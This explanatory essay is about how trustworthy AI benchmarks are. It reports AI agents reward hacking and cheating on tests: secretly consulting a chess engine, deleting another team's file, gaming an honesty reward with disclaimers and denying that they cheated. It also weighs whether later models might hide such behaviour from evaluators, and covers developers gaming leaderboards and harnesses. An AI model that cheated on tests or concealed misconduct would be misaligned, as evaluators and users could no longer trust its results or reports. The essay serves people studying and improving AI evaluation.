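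Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026, according to Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*. Its reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent's behavior counts as reward hacking if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. This isn't cheating by CheatBench's definition, because the agent didn't pass off anyone else's work as its own.

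The rates run from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Three models have published scores on both full tests:

| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

Opus 5.5 is far below the other two models on both tests, but which of those two does worse depends on the test. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's test runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences among the best models mean little.

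The lower figures in the second column are not evidence that models had improved by December, because the tests use different temptations and definitions. The definition may have mattered even more on Cybench, where NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of the records and another audit had found it in 3.4% of the successful runs, whereas Dreadnode found it in 37.1% of passes. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), the full paper behind Dreadnode's figures, tested more models and also counted failed attempts to cheat and probing of the test's infrastructure. An agent that searched for the answer, found nothing and then solved the challenge itself might therefore count as having cheated.

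Small changes in a prompt's wording can also affect how often a model cheats. Phan and colleagues repeated another researcher's chess test, which asked models to show that they could beat the best chess programs. GPT-6 Astra secretly consulted a chess program in 90% of games. When they changed one sentence to ask about its ability against "other players", the rate fell to 15%. Adding "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work" to the CheatBench tasks cut Astra's overall score from 47.4% to 4.2%, but raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 74.9% to 79.6%.

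Researchers also disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. On CheatBench, two older models found fewer of the planted clues than recent ones and acted on fewer of those they found. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models in 475 cybersecurity runs each. All five cheated, but the stronger ones did not cheat more, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). The institute attributes the differences in cheating mainly to how developers trained each model. Both findings could be right, since the institute's models are similar in age and cover a much narrower range of ability than those on CheatBench.

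### Cheating scores as targets

Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. If it does, developers will compete on a score they can influence.

Some of the decline so far looks real. In the nine CheatBench categories that exclude forecasts, Claude Opus 5 scored 49% and its successor, Opus 5.5, scored 11%. On Gray Swan's test, the rate fell from 14.1% to 4.1%. Two organisations using different scenarios found a large drop, which would be surprising if Anthropic had only taught the model to avoid the traps in one test.

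The Center for AI Safety has published CheatBench, so a developer could train a model on similar traps. The model might learn to leave suspicious files alone without becoming more honest about anything else. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent "did not take the opportunities we planted". A developer could also add a reminder about honest work to its own harness. This would be a real improvement for people who use that harness, but might do nothing for those who run the model in another.

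Cheating would be more worrying if training taught models to hide it. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic reversed one training run after its agents learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI could detect worse problems. METR says it could become more concerned if later models show much less bad behaviour, since they may have learned to evade detection. It credits OpenAI with not training against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions.

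CheatBench offers some evidence that models don't yet behave well just because they suspect a test. Agents that voiced this suspicion cheated in 74.6% of runs, compared with 62.3% for the rest. However, an agent has to find the bait before it can cheat, and usually before it can suspect a trap, so a fairer comparison would include only the agents that found it.

Asking a model whether it cheated is also a weak check. In the British tests, models admitted to cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. Evaluators therefore need full records of what agents did and a supply of new scenarios that developers haven't seen. If a model does well on the published traps and badly on the new ones, its developer has probably improved its score more than its behavior.

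## AI rankings that developers can influence

Even if a model never cheats on a test, its developer can improve its ranking by choosing which version to enter, how to run the test and which score to publish.

### Ranking by public vote

LMArena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is often called Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one or declares a tie.

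Counting wins alone would favour models that faced weak opponents, so Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model. A model rated *d* points above another has a 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) chance of beating it. That chance is 64% for a 100-point lead and 51.4% for a 10-point lead.

Voting works for requests without an answer key, such as whether to open a café. Visitors also bring new requests every day, so a model can't do well by memorising answers. But people can only judge what they notice. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well a model does sustained work with real consequences. That may be too harsh, since some visitors will know the subject or test the code they get. Still, votes have the same weakness as the thumbs-up buttons that contributed to GPT-4o's flattery.

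In early April 2025, Meta's new model, Llama 4 Maverick, reached second place in a ranking based on visitors' votes. Users were puzzled because the model they could try seemed worse than others ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta had apparently entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". Visitors may have sincerely preferred the chattier version, so this didn't require fake votes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the launch, later said the company had fudged Llama 4's results.

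### Picking the best of several variants

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had privately tested many variants of a model on Arena before choosing which to release. They counted 27 variants from Meta on the main leaderboard in the month before Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March.

A company that tests several variants and releases the highest scorer can get a higher rating even if the variants are all equally good. Suppose each has a true rating of 1,200 and gets 2,000 votes against equally strong opponents. Ignoring ties, luck moves each measured rating by about 8 points (one standard deviation). The last column adds 2,000 new, unbiased votes to the original ones.

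| Variants tested | Expected rating of the best | After 2,000 new votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,204 | 1,202 |
| 10 | 1,212 | 1,206 |
| 27 | 1,216 | 1,208 |
| 50 | 1,217 | 1,209 |

In its reply to the paper, Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new votes come in. This roughly matches the table. Singh and colleagues found much larger gains in their simulation, but they report about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary and about 50 from 20 in their main text. Arena objected that the size of the gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. Arena is right about this, so neither figure is a good estimate of what companies actually gained.

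Small gains can matter, though, because many models have similar ratings. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the difference was within the margin of error, and by the published margins, identical models would indeed differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But a company that can publish only the higher score would still gain four places by chance.

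New votes don't remove a real difference between variants. The researchers also entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that is harder to put down to chance. According to The Decoder, Arena considers it a good thing if testing helps companies find the version people like best. This is fair if readers of the ranking care about popularity, but for someone choosing a model to do their accounts, a high score may mean that the company picked its most likeable version.

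Companies can also learn from the requests that Arena sends to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena replied that this doesn't establish a gain in its real rankings, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. The researchers cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena's rankings, but a correlation across existing models can't show whether the two would still agree once a developer trains for one of them.

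Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on Arena, and they disclosed this. Arena said it had helped Cohere test more unreleased models that year than it had helped OpenAI or xAI test.

### What Arena changed

Arena first responded that it publishes a score only for the version a company releases, according to the programmer Simon Willison, who found the reply disappointing. The rule doesn't prevent selection, because the company can release the variant that scored highest.

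Arena then said it would label a model's rating "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release, but only if the company had tested more than 10 models in parallel. In the example, those new votes halve the bias from 27 variants, but a company that tests exactly 10 avoids the label. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to publish every private score and limit each company to about three variants at a time. Arena instead planned to state that any developer may test several. That makes access fairer, but it still favours companies that can afford to build many variants.

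LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, as updated in September 2025, limits the leaderboard to generally available models. LMArena also now keeps a public log of changes to its method. It says it had always published results only for publicly available models, but the Llama 4 case suggests it also needs to check that the version on the leaderboard is the one people can use.

Arena also corrects for length and formatting, such as headings and lists. It adds differences in these features to the Bradley–Terry formula and estimates how much each sways voters. Suppose being twice as long helps an answer as much as 30 extra rating points. A model rated 1,230 whose answers are twice as long as its rivals' would then get a corrected rating of 1,200. This makes padding less effective, but it may also penalise a model whose answers are longer because they contain more useful detail. The correction doesn't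 cover flattery or a confident tone, which are much harder to measure.

### One model, several scores

Tests with exact answers also leave developers some discretion. For example, four popular testing programs word the instructions differently for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself, got scores from 74% to 80% for one model by varying the wording and a setting for randomness. With so few questions, though, the differences could be chance.

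The harness mattered far more on SWE-bench Verified. Changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. A good harness can help an agent find the right file or recover from a mistake.

A model can also score lower because of the company hosting it. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that GLM-4.6, another Chinese model, scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond with some hosts and below 40% with others. Some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, and Epoch counted these as failures for this comparison.

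The largest harness effect was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. A model's score depends partly on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published two sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on the day OpenAI launched the model in September 2026. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses features OpenAI designed for its own models.

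The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it choose which notes to carry forward. The second harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness, well above its best result in the standard one.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record got too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but its argument is good because its products use the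 same two settings.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. According to TNW, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, still a large improvement. TNW had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage. It also reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia, so the standard harness lowers the scores of other companies' models as well as OpenAI's.

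Developers can also rerun a test and keep the best result, the same kind of selection as testing many variants on Arena. TNW reports that Fortune found five scores that OpenAI had changed in its launch post after publishing it. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, and two scores for Anthropic's models went up. Two Stanford researchers called the practice "benchmaxxing". Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies explain any revision. Explanations would help, but readers would also need to know how many runs the company made.

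### How two composite indices work

One response to unreliable tests is to combine many of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts 41 benchmarks on one scale, as Epoch AI explains. Few models have taken every test, so Epoch uses models that took several to work out how hard the tests are relative to one another. It then fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which can be written as

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))),

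where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. To fix the scale, Epoch gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

Suppose a model with an ability of 150 takes ten tests, all with a difficulty of 150 and an *s* of 0.1, and scores 50% on each. Its developer then finds a way to raise one score to 80%. That test alone would give an estimated ability of 164, but the ten scores average 53%, which gives 151. With only three tests, the same increase would raise the estimate to 154. The index is therefore easier to move for a model with few published results, particularly if its developer chose which ones to publish.

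The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is closer to the 20-part school score. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, describes version 5.0.1, which averages nine evaluations in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Each category counts for 25%, and each evaluation for 5% to 15%. The company runs the evaluations itself and chooses the weights, whereas Epoch mostly uses the data to determine how much each benchmark matters.

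Some of the nine contain vetoes. An agent scores zero on an office task if it breaks a rule, however much of the task it completes. Code scores zero if it fails any essential check. These vetoes apply only to individual tasks, and the index still adds up the results.

### Whether a composite is harder to move

Developers can raise many test scores at once by training on similar questions, which weakens the argument that composite indexes are harder to game because they combine many tests. In version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, tests without private questions or answers made up 55% of the weight. A developer who gained four points on each of them this way would add 2.2 points to the index. The top three models scored 53, 53 and 51, so that could be enough to move from third to first.

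A much better supported objection to composites is that their component tests and weights keep changing. When Astra came out, it scored 61, the same as Sol and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1, according to TNW. The next day Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 of its composite, in which Astra was four points ahead of Sol but still behind Fable. In version 4.3, released later that month, Astra was six points ahead of Sol and level with Fable. For that version, Artificial Analysis dropped a banking test on which Astra did worse than Sol, added an office test on which Astra beat Fable, and switched to a harder version of Terminal-Bench, a command-line test. Astra's lead over Sol on the harder Terminal-Bench accounts for 1.9 of the six points.

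There is no sign that Artificial Analysis made these changes to help OpenAI. It said that it had planned them for months, that some of the old tests had become too easy for current models, and that it had delayed updates during recent launches to keep the index stable. But the World Bank's changes to Doing Business also moved countries' ranks, even when the changes were reasonably justified. Index scores are also hard to compare over time. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in the August version and 51 in version 4.3, although only the tests had changed.

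Epoch's index is better suited to comparisons over long periods, because it puts old and new benchmarks on the same scale. Adding a benchmark can still change the estimates for models already in the index, but Epoch publishes its code, so outsiders can check how much a given choice affects the results. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper behind the method, and some of its researchers helped write it. Epoch says the index is independent, and nobody has shown that the funding affected a score, but the arrangement deserves watching.

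None of this measures how hard it would be for a developer to raise its score on either index without improving its model. A developer would probably find it harder to change its score by a large amount on a composite than on a single test, but the publisher of a composite makes more choices that can reorder the leaders. A developer could exploit those choices if it could influence them or learn about them early.

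### Private questions, outside testers and fixed harnesses

Developers had trained leading models on some of the public problems in SWE-bench Verified. Keeping questions private makes this harder. Artificial Analysis raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers in its index from 20% to 40% in version 4.2, then to 45% in version 4.3. In the earlier example, a gain of four points on every public test would have added 3.2 points to the index at the 20% weight and 2.2 points at the 45% weight.

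Private questions don't stay entirely private, because the tester usually has to send them to the developer's servers. The developer could store them, as companies can with requests from Arena. Testers can use another host for models whose parameters are public, but then risk the errors that Epoch found. Outsiders also can't inspect private questions for mistakes, so a test that rejects correct answers may go unnoticed for longer.

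Having an outsider run the test stops a developer from choosing its best run, but the developer can still train on public questions or supply a special version of the model. The outsider's choice of harness can also affect scores. When Epoch upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores rose significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

A fixed harness prevents developers from choosing a different one for each model. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes running every model with the same plain command-line tools. This setup is simple and hard for a developer to influence, but ARC-AGI-3 shows how much it can leave out. It may also suit some models better than others, so it doesn't guarantee a fair ranking.

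Epoch recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading commercial products to find out what the best AI can do. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score, clearly labelled. Reporting both seems the most sensible approach, as long as nobody ranks one company's tailored score against another's standard one. A buyer comparing models can start with the standard score. Someone assessing whether a model is dangerous should look at the higher of the two, because a person who wants to misuse the model can choose the harness too.
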